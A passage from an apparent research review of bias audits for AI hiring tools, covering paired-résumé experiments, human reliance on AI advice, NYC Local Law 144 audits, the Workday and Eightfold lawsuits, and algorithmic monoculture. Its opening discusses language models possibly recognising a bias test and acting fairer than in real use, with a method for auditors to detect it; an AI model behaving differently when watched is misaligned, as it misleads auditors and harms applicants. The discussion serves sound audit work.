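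There is little direct evidence on hiring. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair with a simple prompt and less fair when the prompt included Meta's culture page. Test recognition could explain the difference, since the longer prompt looks more like real work. But the prompts also differed in many other ways, and the experiment did not measure whether the models recognised either one as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised test offers some evidence against this explanation, since race had no detectable effect even when the models rarely recognised the test, but it used only 12 invented profiles, too few to be conclusive.

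An auditor can check whether a model recognises the test with fairly little work, by running the same pairs of applications twice, once in an obvious test and once scattered among ordinary applications. If a gap between paired applications appears only in the second run, the model may be recognising the test. The auditor should then trust the second result, whether or not that is the cause.

### The person who makes the decision

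In many companies the model only recommends, and a person decides. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey which found that 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools do not reject applicants without human review. Experiments on the model alone cannot show whether that review corrects a biased model's recommendations.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), studied how 528 people recruited online chose job candidates to interview. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Two candidates were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Choosing three qualified candidates therefore meant favouring one race. The researchers discarded rounds in which the participant picked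 the unqualified candidate. Names and memberships of student and cultural associations signalled the candidates' race.

Participants chose candidates first without advice and then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written these recommendations to a set pattern. Some were neutral, some recommended candidates of only one race, and others had a moderate bias based on the rates at which three embedding models preferred White candidates.

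For high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, participants without advice chose mostly White candidates 49 per cent of the time. When moderately biased AI advice favoured White candidates 74 per cent of the time, participants chose mostly White candidates 75 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 90 per cent when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only candidates of other races. Participants corrected slightly for the most extreme advice but did not correct for the moderate advice.

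This design gives the advice about as much influence as it could have, because the four serious candidates were equally good, participants had to favour one race, and they lost nothing by following the AI. A recruiter may well resist a recommendation for a clearly weaker candidate. The participants were also not professional recruiters, and no one's job depended on their choices. The 90 per cent figure is best read as an upper estimate of how far people follow biased advice when they have no strong reason to prefer anyone.

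Doubting the AI protected participants from its bias only in some cases. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, choices shifted by 4 percentage points on average when severely biased advice matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when equally biased advice went against them. These participants seem to have recognised and resisted the stereotypical bias but missed the opposite bias because they weren't expecting it.

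Taking an implicit association test before choosing between candidates may have reduced the effect. The test measures how quickly a person pairs words or pictures, in this case racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it first made less stereotyped choices, and were about 13 per cent more likely, for example, to favour Black candidates for high-status jobs. This evidence is weak because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' test scores also did not predict their choices, so any benefit probably came from being reminded about stereotypes.

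Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Those in human resources chose between pairs of real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task, and earned more if the person they hired had done well. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a statistical model. The model either used sex and nationality, and so favoured men and Germans, or ignored both.

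The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice, even though the researchers had told them which they were getting. The fair model reduced bias by sex but not by nationality. Italians tended to prefer Italians and Germans to prefer Germans, and their overrides of fair recommendations followed the same pattern. The advice came from a simple statistical model with a score for each characteristic, so a language model's fluent explanations might persuade people more or less. In later interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

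Human judgement can also make results fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching by hand, AI matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by sex than the AI's, and the results were fairer the more people deliberated. These recruiters searched for candidates themselves, whereas the participants in the other two experiments reacted to a recommendation. A company that wants an independent check might therefore ask recruiters to form a view before they see the model's answer.

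### What an audit has to copy

Ul Haq and colleagues warn that a controlled experiment with CVs does not certify a model as fair for hiring. They advise employers to audit the model with real applicant data and to repeat the audit whenever the model changes.

The auditor should start with the complete prompt, including the company description and any instruction against bias. The prompt should also contain the employer's actual job postings, since Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that the wording of a posting alone could shift small models' scores by race and sex. The share of applicants who pass must also match the real share. Models respond so differently to "top 10 per cent" that the auditor has to count how many applicants they accept rather than rely on the instruction.

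The model tested must be the exact version in use, with the same reasoning setting. A vendor's earlier audit of another version is poor evidence, because Gao and colleagues found that the size and direction of gaps varied considerably between models, even from the same developer.

If the model can open an applicant's website or social-media profile, changing the name on the résumé is not enough, because the linked page still shows the original person. The auditor has to build matching pages or switch off the browsing tool, and switching it off means testing a different system. Notes from earlier recruiters can also reveal an applicant's race or sex after someone has removed the name.

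Finally, the audit has to include the recruiter's decisions. The employer can record the model's recommendation and the recruiter's decision separately for every applicant, which shows how often recruiters overrule the model and for which applicants. To measure how the recommendations affect recruiters' decisions, the employer can withhold them for a random share of applications and compare whom recruiters choose with and without them.

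## Evidence from real applicants, published audits and lawsuits

Few researchers have been able to test a language model on real job applicants, because employers rarely release applications. Gaebler and colleagues used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs from a large school district in Texas. Of these, 801 had both a résumé and a video interview. The researchers compared a model's selection rates for the real applicants, then ran a paired experiment on altered copies of the same applications.

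### Two tests on the same applications

About 67 per cent of the 801 applicants were women. About 45 per cent were Black, 39 per cent White and 10 per cent Hispanic. The researchers judged race and sex from the interview videos because applicants' own statements weren't available. GPT-3.5 rated each applicant from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated adverse impact ratios as if the district had advanced everyone who scored at least 3, at least 4, or 5.

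With a cut-off of 5, the model selected women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. With a cut-off of 4, it selected White applicants more often, and men and women about equally. With a cut-off of 3, selection rates hardly differed between groups.

The reversal between 5 and 4 may be due to chance. The pool contained roughly 360 Black and 312 White applicants. If an employer selected 20 per cent of each group, the ratio of their selection rates would be 1.00, but its 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.74 to 1.35. For the 80 or so Hispanic applicants, the interval would run from 0.61 to 1.63. The pool was large for a single employer, but still too small to distinguish equal treatment from a violation of the four-fifths rule.

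More applicants would have narrowed the interval but not explained the gap. Gaebler and colleagues point out that the women and minority applicants may have been better qualified. The paired experiment avoids that problem by comparing versions of the same application. It used eight versions of every application, so each model had 6,408 files to rate.

The models generally rated versions with women's names higher than those with men's names, and versions with Black, Hispanic or Asian names higher than those with White names. In the original test of eight models, the average differences were no more than about 0.2 standard deviations. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), describes the models as "slightly favoring" women and candidates who are not White. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine,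 reports that the study grew to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and found differences that were "often just a few percentage points". Percentage points are an imprecise unit for ratings on a five-point scale, but this description is consistent with the earlier estimates.

A small difference in ratings can still matter when an employer selects few applicants. If two groups' scores followed bell curves with averages 0.1 standard deviations apart, the adverse impact ratio would be 0.92 when half the favoured group passed and 0.84 when a tenth did. That difference in averages is half the one in the earlier example. Ratings from 1 to 5 don't follow a bell curve closely, so these figures are only approximate.

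For GPT-3.5, the two tests gave opposite results on race at a cut-off of 4. The ratio showed that the model selected White applicants more often, but the paired experiment showed that, on average, it rated the same file lower under a White name. Both results can be true if the White applicants' files were stronger in ways that the model rewards. An auditor who had only the ratio might have suspected the model of marking down Black names and tried to correct a bias that ran the other way. The paired experiment alone would not have shown that White applicants were selected more often.

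The researchers also checked whether the model was favoring teachers who resembled the district's pupils because the district is racially diverse. They replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White one in West Virginia, and the pattern stayed the same. It also persisted when they left out the interviews or told the model to follow the EEOC's guidance on discrimination. They ran these checks only on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

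Gaebler and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other jobs or applicant pools. They also did not test whether the ratings identified good teachers. As far as they know, the district used no algorithm, so the study doesn't show how its staff would have responded to the ratings.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023, requires employers to publish figures that researchers otherwise struggle to get. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

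The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. It does not cover an employer that gives equal weight to a model's score and a recruiter's opinion. A language model that returns a score, a ranking or a recommendation can count as a tool, but software that only transcribes interviews does not. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

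For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the adverse impact ratio (which the city calls the impact ratio) by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The categories come from the EEO-1, the federal form that the EEOC has moved to abolish. The law does not require figures on age or disability.

For a tool that produces scores, there may be no selection to count, so the rule substitutes a *scoring rate*:

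$$\text{scoring rate} = \frac{\text{members of the group who score above the median}}{\text{all members of the group}}$$

A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the rule's example, 50 of 92 men and 34 of 76 women score above the median. Their scoring rates are 54.3 and 44.7 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

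This formula lets an auditor compare tools without knowing where each employer sets its cut-off. But few employers interview half their applicants, and a ratio that looks acceptable at the median can be much lower among the top tenth. Language models also often give many applicants the same score, which can make the ratio undefined. If a model gives 55 per cent of applicants a 5 out of 5, for example, the median is 5 and nobody scores above it. The Eightfold study avoided this by counting everyone at or above the median, whereas the city's rule counts only those above it.

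Splitting applicants by race and sex together also produces some very small groups. The rule's example of a selection tool has 2,571 applicants with known race and sex. Of the combined groups, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.80, at 0.79. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as this one does, but must still report the category's number of applicants and selection rate.

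The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, with the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each category. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Local Law 144 does not require the employer to do anything about a disparity. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.40 complies by publishing that number, although a plaintiff could use it in a lawsuit under another law.

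### How many audits employers have posted

Researchers who searched for these audits found very few. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives early figures from one search of 267 employers, in which 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice to applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024), the study that came out of that search, takes its title from the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit. The employer may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, and there is no way to tell which from its website.

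Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*, finding 44 reports over about 18 months. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and position, and came from 31 organisations, some of them vendors. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500 had a report. The city kept no central list, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The law requires an audit every year, but the researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

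In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the city's reviews of companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one instance of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential ones among the same companies. The 17 are unproven, but a gap that large is hard to explain as a difference in judgement.

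DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations. DCI performs bias audits for employers, so stricter enforcement would bring it business. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the maximum penalty is $1,500 a day for each violation. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

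### What the published ratios can show

Two summaries of these audits report different results, mostly because one counted ratios and the other counted audits, though their samples also overlap only in part. Across the 13 separate reports in *Null Compliance*, 96 per cent of the impact ratios were above 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of their audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. A full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.80, about 61 per cent of audits with 23 ratios would have at least one that low. Some of the low ratios will reflect real disparities, and others will come from groups as small as the 17 women in the city's example.

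Gerchick and colleagues grouped each audit's results by sex, by race and by the two combined. Of these sets of results, 23 per cent included a ratio below 0.80, and none of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. In 41 per cent of the sets with a low ratio, the tool had selected a group of non-White applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for a White group. The remaining sets followed no clear pattern.

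The published audits are also a selected sample. Consumer Reports reports that the researchers suspect employers of posting favourable audits and withholding bad ones, because a lawyer may consider a fine for not publishing less risky than an audit that could be used as evidence in a discrimination suit. If they are right, the share of published ratios above 0.80 will overstate how well hiring tools do in general. The audits also cover many kinds of software, not only language models.

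The rule lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which makes it harder to assess any one of them. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other companies' data. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits of HireVue's tools for several employers, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Citizens, appeared to repeat some of the same results. An applicant reading such an audit usually can't tell how much of it describes the company's own hiring. The researchers couldn't identify the job for 62 per cent of the audits.

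As the pymetrics records showed, a high pooled ratio doesn't rule out a disparity for a particular job or employer. A low pooled ratio for a large group is a good reason to ask the vendor for results for each job, though it doesn't prove a disparity.

The rule allows test data when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, and 16 per cent of reports used such data. One audit filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the scores would differ between groups only by chance, however the tool treats real people. Another used test data that produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

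Missing demographic information is a more common problem. Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and 83 per cent of the audits lacked one or both for some of them. In several, more applicants had missing information than had complete information. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move the results. Let $s$ be the number of people selected from a group, $n$ the number of known applicants in the group, and $x$ the number whose group is unknown. The group's true selection rate then lies somewhere in

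$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Both limits are calculated as if every unknown applicant belonged to the group, with the tool rejecting them all for the lower limit and selecting them all for the upper limit.

Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 White applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate is 0.90. Another 300 applicants leave the question about race blank. If the White selection rate stays at 50 per cent, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.56, depending on how many of those 300 are Black and how many of them were selected. By the same calculation, 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.80.

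These limits are very pessimistic, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose the 300 applicants of unknown race have the same racial mix as the others, so that 50 are Black and 250 are White, and the tool selected half of the White ones. The ratio would then drop below 0.80 only if the tool selected fewer than ten of the 50 Black applicants, less than half the rate for those who stated their race. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that applicants of unknown race had the same mix as the rest, the share of ratios that could be below 0.80 fell from 70 to 28 per cent. The lower figure is a fairer estimate of how much the missing data matter, though people who leave the question blank because they expect discrimination may differ from those who answer it.

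Some companies have nevertheless presented these audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor graded tools against its own standards and passed them even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

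### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent lawsuit over automated hiring is against Workday, a software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used its software and was rejected for all of them, sometimes within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could reveal his race to an algorithm. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and its customers control who advances.

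Workday was not the employer for any of those jobs, so Mobley argued that employment law covered it as the employers' "agent", as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. On this theory, an employer that lets software reject applicants has delegated part of its hiring to the software's maker. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the theory proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving the disparate impact claims. At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true, so she ruled that a vendor can be liable as an agent without deciding whether Workday is.

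On 16 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. The judge found that Mobley had alleged a common practice, the use of Workday's AI system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Labor and Employment Law Insights notes that a plaintiff needs to show relatively little at this first step, and the court takes "a more exacting look" after the parties have exchanged evidence. More than 15,000 people have since joined the action.

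Workday has also argued that applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Judge Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, HR Dive reported. Her ruling may not survive an appeal, because two federal appeals courts in other circuits had ruled the other way, in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, reasoning that this would not advance the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

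On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin ruled on a revised complaint that added plaintiffs and claims. She allowed claims under California's employment law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from that state, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also allowed one plaintiff's claim that the software had detected patterns of medical leave and treatment, and so screened her out because of her asthma and history of cancer. She dismissed a race-based disparate-impact claim and a claim that Workday was liable as an employer because it uses the same procedures in its own hiring. Other race claims remained, and in September the plaintiffs asked to represent classes of applicants by race, sex, age and disability.

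Workday responded on 10 November by opposing the classes and asking the judge to break up the age collective, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. If the judge breaks it up, the 15,000 people who joined would have to pursue their claims individually. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of them. Employers choose which features to switch on, and people who joined the collective had applied to 112 employers that used a disputed feature and to nearly 500 that did not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

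Workday also points out that the people who joined the collective report the same rejection or silence at both sets of employers. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. Nearly everyone who joins such a suit has been rejected, so we can't tell from their accounts whether rejection was more common where a feature was on. The argument is much stronger as an objection to the collective itself, because anyone not screened by a feature has no claim about the features.

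The data Workday handed over do not include applicants' ages, which is a more serious weakness in the age claim. According to Workday's filing, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. Without ages, nobody can calculate selection rates for people over and under 40, the usual first step in a disparate-impact case. An expert might estimate ages from graduation dates, but many older applicants leave those off.

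Courts apply a different legal test to disparities by age than to disparities by race or sex. The Uniform Guidelines do not cover age discrimination, so the four-fifths rule has no official role in age cases. An employer can defend itself by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. It also does not have to show that no less discriminatory alternative exists. An employer could therefore lawfully use a screening tool that disadvantages older applicants, on evidence that would not justify the same disparity by race.

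No court has yet found that a Workday feature caused a disparity, and public descriptions of the disputed features do not identify them as general-purpose language models. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Workday says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data. The period at issue covers about six years and began before employers had chat models. The agency ruling could apply to a vendor that screens with a language model, but the case contains no evidence on how such models treat applicants.

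Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut law has barred employers from defending against a discrimination claim by arguing that they relied on AI.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

Two job seekers sued Eightfold AI in a California state court in January 2026 (*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*). They argue that the company's reports on applicants, which include a score for how well each person suits a job, are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, like the background checks that employers buy from other firms. Eightfold disputes this. The plaintiffs don't allege that the company's software favours any group.

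If the plaintiffs are right, an employer would need an applicant's permission to obtain the report, and would have to give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant could then dispute mistakes. The Act also requires firms that compile such reports to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. That duty mainly concerns facts about the person, such as whether they hold a nursing licence, and it probably would not require Eightfold to prove that its scores predict job performance. But an applicant would not need selection rates or a matched résumé under another name to show that the software had recorded the wrong employer.

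### Selection rates before and after adoption

The most informative evidence about deployed models would be an employer's selection rates before and after adopting one, but almost no such data is public for language models. The closest evidence comes from other AI recruitment tools. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, ran two field experiments on recruitment in technology, where most applicants are men. In the first, AI assessment narrowed the gap between the shares of men and women who completed their applications. In the second, human evaluators rated women lower than men unless they could see the applicants' AI scores.

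The results for that tool are encouraging, and they also show that adopting AI can change who applies as well as who succeeds. If more women apply, their selection rate may fall even as the employer hires more of them, as in the earlier example of wider recruiting.

A simple comparison of two years would also be unreliable because the ratio of women's to men's selection rates can fall just because the employer has become more selective. Suppose recruiters used to advance 40 per cent of men and 34 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.85. The employer then adopts a model and, in the same year, receives about four times as many applications for the same number of interviews. If the scores follow bell curves and the gap between the groups is unchanged, a cutoff that advances 10 per cent of men will advance about 7.5 per cent of women. The ratio falls to 0.75, which makes the model appear biased.

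An employer with many vacancies can avoid this by introducing the model for a random half of them and comparing the two halves over the same months. If the employer advances about 20 per cent of all applicants and the model widens the gap between men's and women's advancement rates by 2 percentage points, that change will reach a z of 1.96 only with about 6,100 men and 6,100 women in each half. Few employers receive that many applications for comparable jobs in a year.

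A large vendor's records could help show how hiring software affects different groups. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024. Some of Workday's customers switched on the disputed features and others did not, so an analyst could compare how the gap between groups changed at each set of employers over the same period. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial because employers that chose a feature may differ from the rest. The analyst could use applicants' self-reported race and sex, but someone would first have to collect data on age.

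## Failures that the legal tests do not detect

AI researchers call a model aligned if it pursues its users' goals, for acceptable reasons, and keeps doing so when nobody is checking. An employer who screens applicants with a language model usually wants to interview those most likely to do the job well. A model can fail at this in ways that have little to do with race or sex. Lawyers and social scientists designed their tests to find differences between groups, so the tests miss some of these failures and detect others only when used in a new way.

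### Arbitrary decisions

A decision is arbitrary if it depends on something unrelated to the applicant's suitability, such as chance or the layout of a page. The extreme case is a program that flips a coin for each applicant. It will pass a comparison of selection rates if enough people apply, so the employer never has to show that flipping a coin is job-related.

A paired-résumé experiment would record this failure, but the usual analysis would discard it. If a researcher submits 1,000 pairs to the coin-flipping program, about 500 will be discordant, with roughly 250 favouring each group. Let $b$ and $c$ be the numbers of discordant pairs in each direction and $n$ the number of pairs. Then

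$$\text{callback gap} = \frac{b-c}{n} \approx 0, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n} \approx 50\%$$

McNemar's test asks only whether $b$ and $c$ differ, so an auditor has to report the flip rate as well.

Language models' decisions are more consistent than chance, but may be less consistent than an employer might expect. The shortlists that Ul Haq and colleagues collected changed from run to run on the same CVs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found a similar pattern outside hiring, where a language model judged other models' answers. Repeating the evaluation unchanged moved the overall score by about a point but altered 21.2 per cent of the individual outcomes. Telling the judge to prioritise accuracy altered a further 6.7 per cent, again with little effect on the overall score. A selection rate is also an overall score, so it can stay the same while many of the people selected change.

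The wording and layout of a résumé can matter even more. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each résumé. One version used bullet points, and the others added repetition, turned the bullets into paragraphs, polished the prose or imitated the garbled layout that software produces when it extracts text from a file. A program checked that the facts stayed the same. Six small open-weight models scored every résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of candidates for the same job. Changing the presentation changed the result in 28.5 to 45.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and prompt format.

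The best of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78 per cent of pairs, but 30 per cent of its comparisons still changed with the presentation. Some of these changes were harmless, because a fifth of the comparisons were between candidates designed to be equally good, and a shift from a tie to a narrow preference counted as a change. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones, so the figures are a reason to run this test on a commercial screener, but they do not estimate its results.

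When a model compares candidates directly, the order of the résumés also arbitrarily influences its choice. Roy and colleagues found that Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first, and 58 per cent more often when they came second. The five models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested instead gave the first of four candidates a slight advantage, about as large as any demographic difference in the study. Employers therefore can't correct for the order effect without measuring its direction in the model they use.

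Order effects can also produce a false finding of discrimination. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), models forced to choose between two résumés overwhelmingly picked whichever came first. In comparisons with an Anglo candidate, this produced an adverse impact ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. The disparity disappeared when the models were allowed to declare a tie.

A validity study would expose a coin-flipper, because its scores would not correlate with performance at all. If only part of a model's score is random, the study would find a weaker correlation without revealing why. Let $r_s$ be the correlation between job performance and the stable part of the score, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores from two runs. A single run will then have a validity of about

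$$r = r_s\sqrt{\rho}$$

If $r_s$ is 0.40 and $\rho$ is 0.64, the validity is 0.32. Averaging five runs would raise it to about 0.38. Averaging doesn't remove the effects of layout or wording, because a résumé that loses points for its layout is likely to lose them in every run.

Some products are also less consistent than others. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of commercial chatbots on three jobs, found that the reliability of their ratings "varied dramatically". In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgements on 39 per cent of résumés, so the result for many applicants would depend on which model the employer used.

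An applicant who loses out this way may not have a complaint. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), a study of anti-discrimination law, finds no general right to a hiring decision based on merit or even on rational criteria. It quotes Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that "isolated arbitrary decisions are not of moral concern" unless some other right is at stake. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), which examines the question under Canadian law, notes that legal scholars have written little about it. The employer does have a complaint, because it wanted the best candidates and got a partly random selection, which is an alignment failure whether or not anyone has been wronged.

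### Errors shared across employers

Creel and Hellman take a different view of arbitrary decisions on a large scale, because shutting a person out of many opportunities does a harm that needs justifying. Suppose ten employers each reject 90 per cent of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the share of applicants rejected by all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent. If all ten use the same model with the same prompt, and it gives the same answer every time, the share is 90 per cent. The average applicant gets one interview in either case, but with the shared model a tenth of applicants get ten interviews each and the rest get none. Each employer's selection rates for every group, and so its adverse impact ratios, can be the same in both cases.

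Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*. It can lead to the same people being rejected everywhere, which *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls *outcome homogenisation*. The paper proposes that this will increase even when employers' systems differ but share components, such as training data. Many of the people rejected everywhere will be poor candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down. The failure is that the shared model also wrongly rejects some good candidates every time.

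Monoculture can also hurt employers. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 proof that firms sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms using separate, less accurate methods. In a simple example, two firms each hire one of ten applicants, only one of whom is outstanding. A shared model ranks her first half the time and otherwise puts her in a random lower place. One firm hires the model's first choice and the other its second, so the chance that either firm hires her is about 56 per cent. If each firm instead has its own recruiter who ranks her first only 40 per cent of the time, and the two recruiters make their mistakes independently, the chance rises to about 64 per cent.

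The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, the vendor that screened applicants with online games. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10 per cent of people who applied for four positions were rejected by the models for all four, as were 4 per cent of those who applied for ten positions for all ten. The models rejected 42 per cent of applications on average. If each decision had been independent at that rate, about 3 per cent of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected for all of them, and almost nobody who applied for ten. A more careful baseline, which used each position's own rejection rate, was also lower than the observed figures at every number of applications.

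Bommasani and colleagues then had the vendor score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, but people apply to only some jobs. In a simulation where people applied to jobs that attracted similar applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent. They would have needed only ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

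Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with the experiment by Kline and colleagues on large companies, where the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in quality, and that alone would make employers' decisions agree. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of quality, so they can't separate shared mistakes from shared good judgement. The vendor also reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, which made similar outcomes more likely.

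Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona tested how this could affect hiring. They asked ten open-weight models, each from a different developer, to choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. The models excluded 5.6 per cent of candidates before post-training and 17.3 per cent after it.

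About 1 per cent of candidates would have been excluded if each model had rejected half of them independently, and about 50 per cent if all ten models had always picked the better candidate. The rise from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent could therefore be an improvement, and Bone and colleagues attribute most of it to better agreement about qualifications.

The differences between groups are harder to excuse, because every group had the same qualifications. Exclusion rates after post-training ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across combinations of race, sex and age. Age mattered most. The models excluded 20.1 per cent of older candidates, whose graduation dates put them over 45, and 14.5 per cent of those under 35. Post-training had lowered older candidates' chances with a single model by only 3.6 percentage points on average. But because eight of the ten models shifted in the same direction, older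 candidates were nearly 40 per cent more likely than those under 35 to be rejected almost everywhere.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the commonly cited objections to monoculture fail and that the others have some force but are not decisive. *Strategic Hiring* also mentions a model of the labour market in which sharing an algorithm makes employers worse off but applicants better off on average. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) suggests that hiring may need some arbitrariness to protect against homogenisation, because an applicant rejected by one erratic screener has a fresh chance with the next. Making every model perfectly consistent would remove that chance without correcting any of the errors.

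An audit of a single employer can't reveal errors that several employers share, whichever legal test it uses. A validity study also needs records of how people performed. If employers decide independently, someone wrongly rejected by one firm may do well at another, which can expose the mistake. If they all use the same model, nobody hires that person, so there is no performance to record. To detect shared errors, an auditor would have to put one set of applications through several employers' systems and compare the share that all of them reject with the product of their separate rejection rates. Regulators could do this with vendors' records, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that employers' workforce reports are anonymous totals, which can't be used to link one person's applications, and that the people shut out may not share any trait that discrimination law covers.

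### Preference for the model's own writing

Many applicants now use a chatbot to write their résumés, and the employer may use the same chatbot to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this match gives applicants an advantage. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common and had language models write a new opening summary for each from the rest of its contents. Each model then chose between its own summary and the person's.

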